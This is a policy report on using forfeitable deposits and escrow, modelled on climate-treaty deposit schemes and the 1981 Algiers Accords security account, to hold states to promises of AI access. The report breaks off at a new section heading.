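# Sovereign escrow accounts as precedents for forfeitable deposits in AI access deals

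## What a forfeitable deposit is and why AI access deals might need one

A forfeitable deposit is money that a party to an agreement pays in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. A tenant's deposit against damage is a common example. Governments have tried related arrangements on a much larger scale. Since 1981, money belonging to Iran, Iraq, Libya and Sudan has been held in foreign accounts from which a bank or institution could release it only on set conditions. Money from them was used to settle old claims, buy food under sanctions and compensate victims of terrorism. These accounts are the nearest precedents for securing an AI access deal, a newer kind of agreement in which one state promises another the use of AI models, computing power or related technology, often in return for restraint. This report calls the state that promises access the promising state and the state waiting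 for it the receiving state.

### Why a promising state might stall

The problem is that the receiving state acts first, for example by agreeing to keep dangerous AI models from spreading or not to train large ones of its own. By the time the promising state owes access, it already has much of what it bargained for, so it may gain more by withholding access than by providing it.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, give one reason to offer such a bargain: a state that can count on a share of AI's benefits has less reason to join a risky race to build its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, likewise combine technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. But the receiving state has to believe it will get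 its share. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could renege, and that a country which had planned around the promised benefits might then be more vulnerable than if nobody had promised it anything. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, imagines China giving up its most advanced AI work under an agreement with the United States, which could then defect, keep sole control of the technology and leave China "with little to show for its costly commitment".

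A state can break such a promise by refusing access outright, but it can also stall by repeatedly finding reasons to delay. Some of these reasons will be good ones. *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, describes three pressures that already limit who gets the best models. Developers fear misuse and the copying of their models. Every additional user takes up scarce chips. And once the US government controls the flow of access, it may use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes. As an example of such leverage, Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that the United States brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain.

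Delay harms a receiving state even if it eventually gets access. A country that has a better model than everyone else for six months or a year may use that time to pull ahead in research and software, and the advantage may compound. A receiving state that gets the model only after that has lost much of the value of access.

Countries may need a treaty to secure access to good AI, because the market may not provide it reliably. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, and that market forces alone might spread the benefits. But in April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a few selected organisations. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) then reported on June 13 that the US Commerce Department had blocked foreign access to two newer Anthropic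 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the department had lifted the restrictions after a security review. The block was a security measure and is not evidence of stalling on an access deal, but it shows that a government can switch off access at very short notice. If that happened under an access deal, the receiving state would have a hard time telling whether the delay was prudent or a way of stalling.

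Proposals to limit AI development raise the same problem over longer periods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train any model, with the NATO countries and China as signatories. The agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Finke recognises that someone may work to keep the limits in place after they stop being necessary, and a fixed end date gives some protection against that. However, the end date restores the signatories' freedom to train without giving anyone access, so a state that was behind when the cap began may still be behind when it ends.

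*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with no end date. Its halt would last until AI development can proceed safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses might persuade other states to join. A smaller country that signed would restrain itself from the first day and depend on the leading powers for its reward.

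### What there is to withhold

Dennis and colleagues divide "access" into resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and a share of the money. For a receiving state worried about delay, the more useful question is how easily the other side can withhold each one.

Money is the simplest deposit. The recipient can spend it on anything, and the payer cannot easily get it back. But money does not guarantee that the recipient can get a model, especially one its owner refuses to sell.

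Computing power means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A promising state can provide it by shipping chips to the receiving state or by giving that state access to distant data centres over the internet. Dennis and colleagues see one attraction of remote access in the provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed, but for the receiving state that ability is the danger. Chips are also of little use in a country without the engineers to use them.

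A state can promise access to AI models through an ordinary application or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. The developer can cut the connection at any time. Justen concludes from this that benefits that are easy to revoke need more credibility behind them than other benefits do.

The last kind of access is to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and the chips to run it needs no further permission to use the model, so a leading state will be reluctant to share them. Justen classes sharing frontier weights as a transfer of power, which goes well beyond a transfer of benefits.

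So a state that promises AI access will probably be most willing to offer the forms it can most easily delay. It can also deliver less than it seemed to promise. Justen lists ways the United States might share AI without giving up its lead, including offering models one to three generations old, offering narrow models instead of general ones, and running models more slowly. These precautions are sensible, but they would also let a state claim it had provided access on time when it had provided only a slow connection to an old model.

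### The parts of an escrow

Escrow is money or property that a third party holds and releases only when agreed conditions are met. In a house sale, the buyer may pay a neutral agent, who passes the money to the seller once the house changes hands. This way, neither side has to trust the other with both the house and the money.

Any escrow has a depositor, who puts the money in; a custodian, the bank or institution that holds it; and a trigger, the event or finding that releases or forfeits it. It usually also has a decider, the person or body whose finding sets off the trigger. An escrow can do without a decider if its trigger is as simple as a date, but whether a state has received "access" to AI is harder to establish.

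The June 2026 episode shows that whether a deposit is forfeited can depend on how the promise is worded. Leicht favours promises of parity, under which a foreign market gets whatever models the American market gets. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht argued that the Fable order did not violate parity, because no market, including the American one, had the model at that point. A deposit tied to parity would not have been forfeited, but one tied to working access on a given day in mid-June would have been, unless the agreement made an exception for security reviews. A state that wanted to stall would try to use such an exception.

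### Deposits, withheld payments and ring-fenced revenue

Three arrangements are called escrow, and they affect a state's incentive to stall in different ways. Suppose State A has promised State B the use of a model by January 1.

With a forfeitable deposit, A places $10 million of its own with a custodian. If B has access by January 1, A gets the money back; otherwise, B gets it.

A withheld payment is money that a party is owed but doesn't receive until it performs. B pays the custodian the $10 million it owes A for the access, and A collects the money when it delivers, whether in January or the following December.

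Ring-fenced revenue is a state's income held in an account and spent only on approved purposes. For example, if state A sells $10 million of oil, the buyer pays the account's custodian, and A may spend the money on food and medicine but not on weapons.

The third arrangement does nothing to discourage stalling, because it controls what A buys and the balance stays the same whether or not A keeps its promise to B. In both of the first two, A receives $10 million after it performs, but delay costs A far more under the deposit. Suppose money earns 5 percent a year. If A delivers a year late, it still collects the withheld payment and loses only about $500,000 in interest, whereas it would lose the whole $10 million deposit. If holding the model back for that year is worth $2 million to A, the withheld payment will not stop it but the deposit will, provided A really expects to lose the money.

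B can close the gap by cancelling the payment on January 1. A then stands to lose $10 million either way, and the remaining difference is who originally owned the money.

In an AI access deal, a receiving state that pays in cash can withhold the cash. A receiving state that offers restraint instead, such as not training models for a year, has nothing to put in escrow and cannot get that year back if the deal fails. The security therefore has to come from the state promising access, which is the main argument for a deposit.

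The argument has limits. The receiving state can stop restraining itself, and Justen suggests building agreements around that fact, in small reversible steps. For example, China might halt its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke its word. This gives the receiving state some leverage for as long as it can revive the programme, but it does not make up for the lost time. A deposit could compensate for that time, at least in money, although it deters only if the promising state would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by waiting.

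### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a deposit that a state would lose if AI access came late. The closest is a line and a footnote in Justen's essay, which mentions escrow as one way to make promises about sharing AI more credible. Each party would put valuable resources into escrow and get them back by default, but a party that defected would lose its resources, possibly to its competitor. Justen calls the idea speculative and doesn't discuss lateness, the size of the deposit or who would rule on a breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses escrow at more length, but as backing for an American promise not to use powerful AI against other states' survival, rather than a promise of access.

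Leicht's own plan would achieve a similar result without an escrow account. Countries outside the United States would offer American data centres cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for contracts that promise them the best models. A company that broke its contract would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. Its investment would therefore work much like a deposit, except that the money at risk would belong to a company, and the host country would enforce the penalty itself instead of leaving that to a neutral custodian. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that no existing deal included such a guarantee.

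Justen adds in the same footnote that escrow accounts have a history in international relations, but has not looked into the details. That history is mixed, and most of it is not about deposits.

The account that most resembles a forfeitable deposit is the one Iran and the United States set up under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the Tehran hostage crisis. It held Iranian money, and Iran lost some of it each time a tribunal in The Hague ordered a payment from it to American claimants. Iran also agreed to replenish the account when it fell below a set level. However, the claims arose mostly from old debts, broken contracts and seized property, so the account secured payment of what Iran was found to owe rather than penalizing it for missing a future deadline.

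The Oil-for-Food account, which received Iraq's oil income from 1996 to 2003, is the clearest case of ring-fenced revenue. The Iranian money moved to Qatar in 2023 falls into the same category, because Iran was to spend it only on humanitarian goods.

The remaining accounts most closely resemble withheld payments. From 2014, Iran received installments of its blocked funds (money a state owns but cannot use because of another state's sanctions) as it carried out steps to limit its nuclear programme. Libya and Sudan set aside compensation for American victims of terrorism, who could collect it only after the United States had taken steps such as lifting sanctions or restoring legal immunity. The Libyan and Sudanese accounts fit only loosely, because the US government had to act but the money went to private claimants.

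No state in these cases put up its own money as security for handing over a technology on time. Any lessons for AI access are inferences from accounts that states set up for other purposes.

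## Treaty deposits in theory and in laboratory tests

Most of the theory on forfeitable deposits between states comes from economists who work on climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but every country benefits, including those that cut nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and it gives each country a reason to leave the effort to the others. A government can fine people who don't do their share, but nobody has that power over countries, so a deposit takes the place of the fine.

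### How a deposit changes the choice

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) describes a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution, such as the World Bank. If every player pays, they each decide in the second stage how much to contribute to the public good. The institution returns the deposit of each player who contributes the full agreed share and keeps the deposit of anyone who contributes less. If any player refuses to pay the deposit, the others get theirs back and everyone can contribute any amount without penalty. In the journal version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), players get their deposits back as soon as they contribute.

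Suppose four countries have 20 units of money each and agree to contribute 10 each. Each unit contributed is worth 0.4 units to every country, including the contributor. A country that contributes 10 gets back only 4 from its own contribution, so it loses 6 by contributing. If all four contribute, each ends up with the 10 units it kept plus 0.4 times 40, or 26 in total. But a country that withholds its share while the other three contribute ends up with 32. All four have the same incentive to withhold, so without a deposit none of them contributes and they all stay at 20.

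Now suppose each country has paid a deposit of 7. A country that withholds ends up with 25 instead of 32, which is worse than the 26 it would have had by contributing. If the deposit were only 5, the country would end up with 27 and would still withhold. At exactly 6 it would have no reason to prefer either. The deposit has to be larger than what the country gains by breaking its promise, which Gerber and Wichardt write as

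d > (a − b)c

where d is the deposit, c is the promised contribution, a is what it costs the country to contribute one unit and b is the benefit the country itself gets from that unit. In the example, a is 1, b is 0.4 and c is 10, so d must be more than 6. The other countries' contributions do not appear in the formula, because a country benefits from them whether or not it makes its own. Once all the deposits are in, contributing is therefore the best choice whatever anyone else does. The numbers can also differ between countries, in which case each needs a deposit of its own size.

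A country must be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time. A country with only 10 units could not promise all 10, because it would have nothing left for a deposit. Gerber and Wichardt's formula limits its promise to 6.25 units, backed by a deposit of 3.75. They suggest dividing an ambitious project into yearly steps, so that a country gets its deposit back after each step and uses it again for the next.

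An AI access deal could apply this idea by having a state promise access to one model this year and a better one next year, with the same money backing each promise. This resembles Justen's proposal to build agreements out of small reversible steps. Dividing the deal this way would not help much if nearly all the value lay in a single model, because the state would gain just as much from withholding that model however many steps came before it.

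In this scheme, the institution only has to resist demands to repay a forfeited deposit, which Gerber and Wichardt consider far easier than pursuing anyone for money. The players can also carry the burden of proof, since they want their money back. In an access deal, the state that promised access would have to show that it had provided it, and the receiving state would not have to prove delay. This is an advantage for a receiving state that can't see inside another country's data centres.

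### Getting everyone to join

A country has little reason to refuse to pay the deposit in the first stage. If another country refuses, it gets its money back, and if none does, it ends up with 26 units instead of 20. The scheme can still fail at this stage if two countries refuse, because neither can rescue the agreement alone and so neither gains by switching. Gerber and Wichardt show that a small administrative fee makes this problem worse. A country that pays when others do not loses the fee, so it will want to be sure of the others before it pays.

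Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested treaty deposits in a laboratory. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members decided what to contribute and got their deposits back if they complied. If too few joined, the deposits were refunded and everyone played an ordinary game of voluntary contributions. Groups captured almost all the possible gains from cooperation when the agreement required everyone to join. The deposits worked far less well, and in some cases disrupted cooperation, when only some participants had to join.

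In the example with four countries, free riding may persist if an agreement can go ahead with three members. A country that expects the other three to join will get 32 units by staying out and 26 by joining, so every country would like to be the one that stays out. Free riding therefore moves from the second stage to the first, where the deposit can't prevent it because a country that never paid one has nothing to forfeit.

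Requiring every country to join solves the problem in theory, but Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubt that states would stick to such a rule. If one country refused, the others' threat to cancel the agreement would be hard to believe, because they would usually do better by going ahead without it. In the example, the three remaining countries would get 22 units each with an agreement and 20 without one. Gersbach and colleagues cite the Paris Agreement on climate change, where almost all the other members said they would carry on after the United States announced its withdrawal. The rule worked best in the laboratory, where an experimenter can enforce it, but a large group of states would be tempted to drop it.

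This objection is weaker against an AI access deal between two states, because if either refuses, there is no agreement for the other to continue. Access is also not a public good, since the state promising it can deny it to anyone who has not signed. Restraint is closer to a public good, because a country outside the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would be safer once others had stopped building dangerous AI, and could keep building its own. So a deposit seems better suited to holding one state to its promise of access than to getting every country to join a halt.

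### Penalties and signals

Deposits may help even when they are too small to deter countries from withholding contributions. In the experiments reported in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), members paid a refundable deposit when they ratified an agreement. This raised contributions to the public good, and the agreement remained highly effective when participants were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Deposits too small to deter a purely selfish player also helped. In the earlier example, a deposit of 3 would be too small in this sense, because a country that withheld would still end up with 29 units, compared with 26 if it contributed.

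Cherry and McEvoy conclude that the deposit worked as a coordination device. A plausible reason is that many people will contribute if they expect others to, and seeing others pay a deposit raises that expectation. Later work includes a 2025 article by McGinty, Cherry, McEvoy and Campoverde, listed on CitEc's profile of McEvoy, which combines theory and experiments on monetary deposits for global public goods.

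Before the 2017 study, *The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin 2016) proposed a fund that relied on much the same effect. States could register any treaty with this Commons Management Fund, an international body that might operate under the United Nations. Each state would deposit a very large sum, perhaps a fixed percentage of its GDP so that poor states could take part, and would get it back with interest when the treaty ended. The fund would investigate alleged breaches. It would keep part of the deposit for a minor breach and could keep all of it for a major one. In one variant, it would give forfeited money to other members so that they had a reason to watch each other.

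Druzin sees the deposit mainly as a signal of a government's intentions and compares it to a rental damage deposit. If a tenant can afford the deposit but won't pay it, the landlord has a fair idea of how they will treat the property. A government that intends to cheat expects to lose its deposit, so it has less reason to pay than one that intends to comply and expects a refund. Other members can therefore treat willingness to pay as evidence of good faith. Agreeing to future sanctions is weaker evidence, because a government may leave the treaty before anyone imposes them. Druzin also worries that punishment can backfire in a climate treaty, because members who see that one of them has cheated may lose confidence in the rest and leave.

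The argument assumes that states want to comply and hold back only because they distrust each other. Druzin's main example doesn't quite fit that assumption. In it, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo each decide whether to conserve Lake Tanganyika, which they share. Each scores 3 points if both conserve the lake and 1 if neither does. If only one conserves it, that country scores 0 and the other scores 5. Even if Tanzania is certain that its neighbour will conserve the lake, it does better by not conserving, with 5 points instead of 3, so trust alone will not save the lake. A deposit worth more than 2 points would, because a country that cheated would lose the deposit and end up with less than 3.

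Druzin suggests at one point that the deposit could be just high enough to cancel the gain from cheating, which is the same condition Gerber and Wichardt set. But Druzin also holds that any deposit is better than none, and the 2017 experiments give that view some support. It is unclear whether a small deposit would help in an AI access deal too.

A small deposit probably would not help much against stalling. A country that holds back from cutting its emissions may fear that others won't cut theirs, but a promising state that stalls on AI access has no such fear, because the receiving state has already done its part. Druzin accepts that treaties need heavier enforcement when a state's incentives change after it signs, as they do here. A deposit would still be useful as a signal when the receiving state is deciding whether to restrain itself. But a promising state with much to gain from delay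 could pay a small deposit and write it off.

### Refunds that depend on performance

Gerber and Wichardt's rule is all or nothing. In their game, a country that has promised 10 units loses the same deposit whether it contributes 9 or nothing, so if it can't contribute all 10, the deposit gives it no reason to contribute any. The rule causes a similar problem when a promise has a deadline, because a state that has lost its deposit by failing to deliver by January 1 loses no more by waiting until December.

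The refunding club that Gersbach and colleagues propose avoids this. Members pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money and pays some of it back each year. Each country's refund depends on how much it has cut its emissions compared with the others, with a weighting factor to allow for differences between countries. A country that cuts slightly less gets slightly less back, so it always has a reason to cut a bit more. A country that leaves the club loses its claim to all future refunds.

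An access deal could copy this in two ways. The promising state might lose part of its deposit for each month of delay, which would give it a reason to deliver late rather than never. Or it might get the deposit back in installments for as long as access continued, so that it could not switch a model on by the due date, collect the whole deposit and switch the model off a week later. Either would require somebody to measure access over time, which is harder than measuring tonnes of carbon because it isn't obvious how much credit a slow connection to an old model should earn.

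Using a climate model that divides the world into twelve regions, Gersbach and colleagues also estimate that a fund of about $2.64 trillion could keep all twelve in an agreement that limited warming to roughly 2.4°C. The agreement would close about half the gap in total emissions between countries acting alone and the best joint outcome. They put the sum at 0.326 percent of world GDP in 2015, but their figures for yearly refunds imply a world GDP of about $81 trillion, which would make it about 3.3 percent. The lower percentage may be a share of ten years' output, since their model runs in ten-year periods. They describe the exercise as an illustration, but it suggests that a deposit large enough to change what major powers do could be very large.

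The incentive to comply doesn't depend on who provides the money. A member of the club cuts emissions to earn refunds, and it would do so even if a richer country had paid its fee. Gersbach and colleagues therefore let developing countries pay less. In an access deal, a third country could likewise provide some of the money, provided that the state making the promise received it for delivering on time and lost it otherwise.

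Somebody does have to pay before the state is tempted to break its promise. Gersbach and colleagues consider letting countries borrow their fees from the fund, so that no money would have to change hands at the start. But a country could then stop cutting emissions and default on the loan as well, so they would rather have countries borrow on the capital market. If the custodian lent the deposit to the state making the promise, the arrangement would have the same flaw, because the loan would amount to a second promise from a state whose first promise was in doubt.

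Paying in installments carries a similar risk. Druzin would allow reluctant governments to start with a small deposit and increase it over time. This has some appeal for AI access, because the deposit would be largest close to the delivery date, when the temptation to stall is likely to be greatest. But Gersbach and colleagues note that governments must decide again whether to take part at each new round of payments. A state that had decided to stall on its promise could refuse to add to its deposit and lose only what it had already paid.

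### Where an access deal differs from the models

Gerber and Wichardt let their players differ in wealth, costs and benefits, and Gersbach and colleagues give each country its own costs and damages. An access deal is asymmetric in a different way, because the receiving state acts first, whereas every country in the climate models takes the same kind of action at the same time.

The deposit condition still holds after this change. If the promising state would gain 6 units by withholding access after the receiving state has restrained itself for a year, a deposit of more than 6 units still makes it better off delivering. A receiving state that can work this out has a reason to restrain itself. Only the promising state needs to pay a deposit, as long as it can check that the restraint has happened before it has to deliver. If the receiving state also owes restraint after it gets the model, the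 promising state may ask for security in return, especially if it is handing over model weights that it can't take back.

The order of events complicates the refund. Under Gerber and Wichardt's rules, a player gets its deposit back if it contributes and loses it if it doesn't, whatever the other players do. No state making the promise is likely to accept those terms, because it will want its money back if the receiving state secretly trained a forbidden model. That condition is fair, but it gives a state an obvious way to stall, by accusing the other side of cheating. The custodian can then no longer decide whether to return the money by checking one fact about one party, and somebody has to settle a dispute between the two states.

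The effect of a forfeited deposit also depends on who receives it. In Gerber and Wichardt's game, no player receives the money. If it goes to the receiving state, as in the earlier example of State A and State B, it compensates that state for lost time but can also give it an interest in failure. Suppose the deposit is worth 7 units and timely access is worth 5. The receiving state would then be better off if access came late, and might find faults in the model or delay the paperwork. Giving the money to a third party would remove that incentive but leave the receiving state uncompensated.

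All of these calculations assume that a state which breaks its promise will certainly lose its deposit. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that enforcement has to deter cheating and that states have to believe it will be carried out. McEvoy also considers how imperfect monitoring and uncertainty affect a deposit scheme. For example, if a state thinks it has an even chance of keeping its deposit after a breach, a deposit of 7 units represents an expected loss of only 3.5. To outweigh a gain of 6, the deposit would have to exceed 12. A state also has less reason to deliver if it might lose its deposit anyway.

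In a laboratory, the experimenter holds the money and participants cannot take it back. Gerber and Wichardt assume an institution that holds deposits just as securely, and Gersbach and colleagues leave the governance of their fund to future research. A state with the world's most advanced AI could pressure a custodian far more than a participant can pressure an experimenter, for example by threatening a bank's business or passing a law that forbids the bank to pay. Keeping a deposit is easier than collecting a fine only if the depositor cannot coerce the custodian, and a bank has to obey the courts of the country where it operates.

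## The Algiers Accords security account, 1981 onward

Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and ten days later the US government froze Iran's assets. A year later, Iran still held 52 Americans and the United States still held billions of dollars of Iran's money. Neither government could safely act first, because the other could then keep what it held, so they needed a custodian that neither could coerce.

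Algeria mediated, and on January 19, 1981, its government issued two declarations, known as the Algiers Declarations or Algiers Accords, recording what each side had agreed to. The United States would lift the freeze and return Iran's assets, and Iran would release the hostages. Americans with claims against Iran would drop their lawsuits and take the claims to the new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague.

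### Trading the hostages for the money

Under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the United States first moved $7.955 billion in Iranian cash, gold and securities into escrow at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the money had arrived, Iran had to let the hostages leave. The funds could be released from escrow once the Algerian government certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran safely.

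Until then, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran gave notice, the money went back to the United States. If the United States gave notice, Iran could still earn the money by getting the hostages out within the 72 hours, so the United States could not avoid paying by canceling while they were on their way to the airport. The hostages left Iran on January 20.

This escrow worked quickly because each side had to act only once and a third party could easily check whether it had done so. An AI access deal could use the same method for a shipment of chips. The method would be harder to use for several years of access to a model, because no single event would prove that the state that made the promise had kept it.

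Iran received about $2.87 billion of the $7.955 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York took $3.667 billion to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran, and another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow in London to cover other bank debts and disputes.

### How the security account worked

Many American companies had sued Iran in US courts. Some had won attachments, which are court orders that hold a defendant's assets while a claim is pending. The United States agreed to cancel the attachments so that Iran could have its assets back, and the security account was set up to give the companies a replacement.

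The security account's money came from Iranian deposits in the American branches of US banks. Half of each sum from the banks was to go to Iran and half into the account, until the account held $1 billion. Everything after that was to go to Iran. But the money arrived all at once. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States transferred $2.038 billion in August 1981, of which $1 billion went into the account and the rest to Iran.

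The two governments had planned to finish the arrangements for the account within 30 days of the January declarations, but the banks did not sign their agreement until August 17. Neither side had put up a deposit that it would forfeit for causing a delay. Iran had already released the hostages and had to wait for its half of the money.

Iran also agreed to make new deposits promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million, to bring the account back to that level. This duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it. Iran owned the money throughout and would get back whatever was left.

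As escrow agent, Algeria's central bank gave the payment instructions. The N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, managed by the Dutch central bank, was the custodian. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York acted for the United States, and Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, acted for Iran. The tribunal decided the claims. Iran and the United States each appoint three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three.

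A Dutch court might still have ordered the money's release to one of Iran's other creditors. In an agreement published in the official Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1981), the Netherlands reduced that risk by giving Algeria's central bank immunity from Dutch courts in disputes over the funds' presence in the country. The banks' own agreement allowed lawsuits against the custodian only in Amsterdam. It also let the custodian and the escrow agent disregard any tribunal decision that harmed their rights under it.

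The Accords did not settle who would get the interest on the security account. The United States wanted it added to the account, and Iran wanted it back. In 1982 the tribunal put the interest in a separate account, which Iran could use to top up the security account unless the two governments agreed otherwise. The United States later said Iran had argued in that case that the security account did not need the interest, because Iran had promised to replenish the account.

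### From an award to a payment

Sperry, an American technology company, had an attachment on Iranian assets before the Accords. Presidential orders cancelled the attachment and barred the company from pursuing its claim in American courts, so Sperry filed with the tribunal. It settled with Iran for $2.8 million, and the tribunal recorded the settlement as an award, which was required before the security account could pay it.

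The tribunal then had to notify Algeria's central bank, which would tell the custodian to pay. The money went from the account to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and from there to the claimant, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a later case about Sperry's award. Iran did not have to approve the payment, so it could not hold up an award by refusing. The two governments could control the timing when both wanted to. In a May 1990 settlement published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), they agreed that the notice to the central bank should not go out before July 15, but in June they asked the tribunal to issue the award without delay.

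The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* argued that the account had saved Sperry the expense of finding and seizing Iranian property. The government had a reason to stress this benefit, because it was defending a law that took 1.5 percent of such awards for the Treasury, or about $42,000 of Sperry's $2.8 million. But the benefit was real, because a company that wins a judgment against a foreign state often struggles to find property that a court will let it seize.

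Americans' claims of less than $250,000 were settled together in May 1990 for a lump sum from the security account, and a US commission then decided how much each claimant should get. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 claims and 1,066 awards, worth $41.6 million before interest. The fund had grown to $57.8 million, enough to pay the awards in full but only about 35 percent of the interest on them. According to the department's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014), the payments were substantially complete by May 1995, more than 14 years after the Accords.

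The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* puts the number of private American claims at about 4,700, although the tribunal's own *About* page puts the total for all claims at about 3,800. Americans won more than $2.5 billion in awards. The account started with $1 billion, so if it paid all the awards, as Iran told the tribunal it had, at least $1.5 billion must have come from interest and Iran's new deposits. The balance often fell below $500 million during the first decade, and Iran topped it up.

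### Iran stops replenishing

On November 5, 1992, after several large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million. The custodian notified Bank Markazi by telex the same day, but this time Iran did not bring the account back to $500 million. The United States wrote to Iran in January 1993 to demand compliance, and in September it filed a claim with the tribunal, Case A28.

A little money went back into the account while the case was pending. In February 1996, the two governments settled several disputes at once, including one over an Iranian airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes had shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Under the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996), the United States paid $131.8 million. *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (McAsey, 2016) reports that $61.8 million of this was for the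 victims' families. Bank Markazi received $55 million, and $15 million went into the security account.

The account was about $246 million short when Iran stopped replenishing it, so the $15 million covered about 6 percent of the gap. If the $55 million had gone there too, the settlement would have covered more than a quarter of the gap. The United States was paying Iran directly while Iran owed the account far more than it received.

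### The arguments in Case A28

Iran argued mainly that it no longer needed to keep so much money in the account. It said that by the November 1999 hearing only two private American claims were left, worth no more than $62 million before interest. The account had held about four times that amount when Iran stopped topping it up. The account's sole purpose under the Declaration was to secure and pay claims against Iran, and it had paid every award in full. Iran thought it absurd to lock up $500 million when it might owe only a small fraction of that.

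The United States replied that Iran had promised a fixed minimum, whatever the value of the remaining claims. It cited a December 1980 message in which Iran had offered a guarantee that would "never drop below $500 million". It also argued that the remaining claims exceeded $500 million once its own counterclaim was included. That counterclaim accused Iran of failing to protect classified information that came with American weapons. Iran answered that a counterclaim was not a claim, so the account did not have to cover it.

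In its defence, Iran also argued that the account was an exceptional burden, because the United States had put up no security for its own debts. It said that falling oil prices, the war with Iraq and hostile American acts had left it less able to pay. It therefore claimed that it should be free to perform its duty approximately, by keeping enough in the account for the remaining claims.

On December 19, 2000, the tribunal rejected these arguments. It found that the wording clearly set the minimum at $500 million until the president issued the certificate. The two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as the tribunal dealt with the claims, but they had not. The account had to secure payment as well as make it, and a balance below the minimum did not provide the security that Iran had promised. The tribunal rejected the hardship argument because oil prices had always gone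 up and down, the war with Iraq had already begun when Iran signed, and Iran had not said that it was unable to pay.

The tribunal also considered whether anyone could check that the smaller balance was enough, and concluded that the only proper way would be to decide every remaining claim first. This is a good argument for a fixed minimum in an AI access deal. A bank statement can show whether a deposit has fallen below $500 million, but judging whether a deposit is "sufficient" requires estimating what a state might owe for a breach that hasn't happened yet.

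The United States asked the tribunal to order Iran to replenish the account. It also asked for permission to pay any money it owed Iran into the account until the balance reached $500 million, which would have required no cooperation from Iran. The tribunal found that Iran had been in breach for eight years, but it refused both requests because it expected Iran to comply from then on.

The tribunal also welcomed Iran's pledge at the hearing to provide more money if an award ever required it. But the account was meant to spare claimants from having to rely on pledges, even sincere ones. One member, who dissented in part, would have found no breach and thought Iran deserved credit for keeping its promises for twenty years.

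### The second attempt, Case A33

Iran still did not replenish the account. In August 2001, the United States asked again for an order, and the tribunal refused within three weeks. The United States then brought a new claim, Case A33. This time it also asked the tribunal to stop work on Iran's claims until Iran complied.

Iran argued that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had already refused to issue the order and could not now issue it. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the tribunal held that it had refused only because it expected Iran to comply, and Iran had not. It therefore "requested" that Iran comply, its usual wording for orders to governments. But it would not suspend Iran's claims, because the two governments had set it up to decide them. It acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions and said that the request was all it could do.

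By then, nearly 12 years had passed since the balance fell below the minimum. Iran had kept the use of more than $200 million that should have been in the account and had paid no penalty. The two sides also shared the legal costs of the two cases equally, because the tribunal did not award costs in disputes over the Accords.

The breach seems to have cost private claimants nothing. Iran told the tribunal at the 2003 hearing that no American private claim was left unpaid, and in 2016 the State Department confirmed that all of them had been resolved in the tribunal's first 20 years. Iran's forecast in Case A28 was right, at least about these claims. But Iran had still broken its promise, and if the forecast had been wrong, the claimants would have had to depend on its goodwill.

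The money already in the Netherlands worked as security because Iran could not take it back. New deposits depended on Iran's willingness to pay, and Iran stopped once it thought they were unnecessary. Gersbach and colleagues' warning about paying in installments applies here too. A receiving state therefore has reason to ask for the whole deposit before it begins to restrain itself. A promise to top up the deposit later would be worth much less, unless the custodian already held something it could take if the money didn't arrive.

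### Claims against the United States

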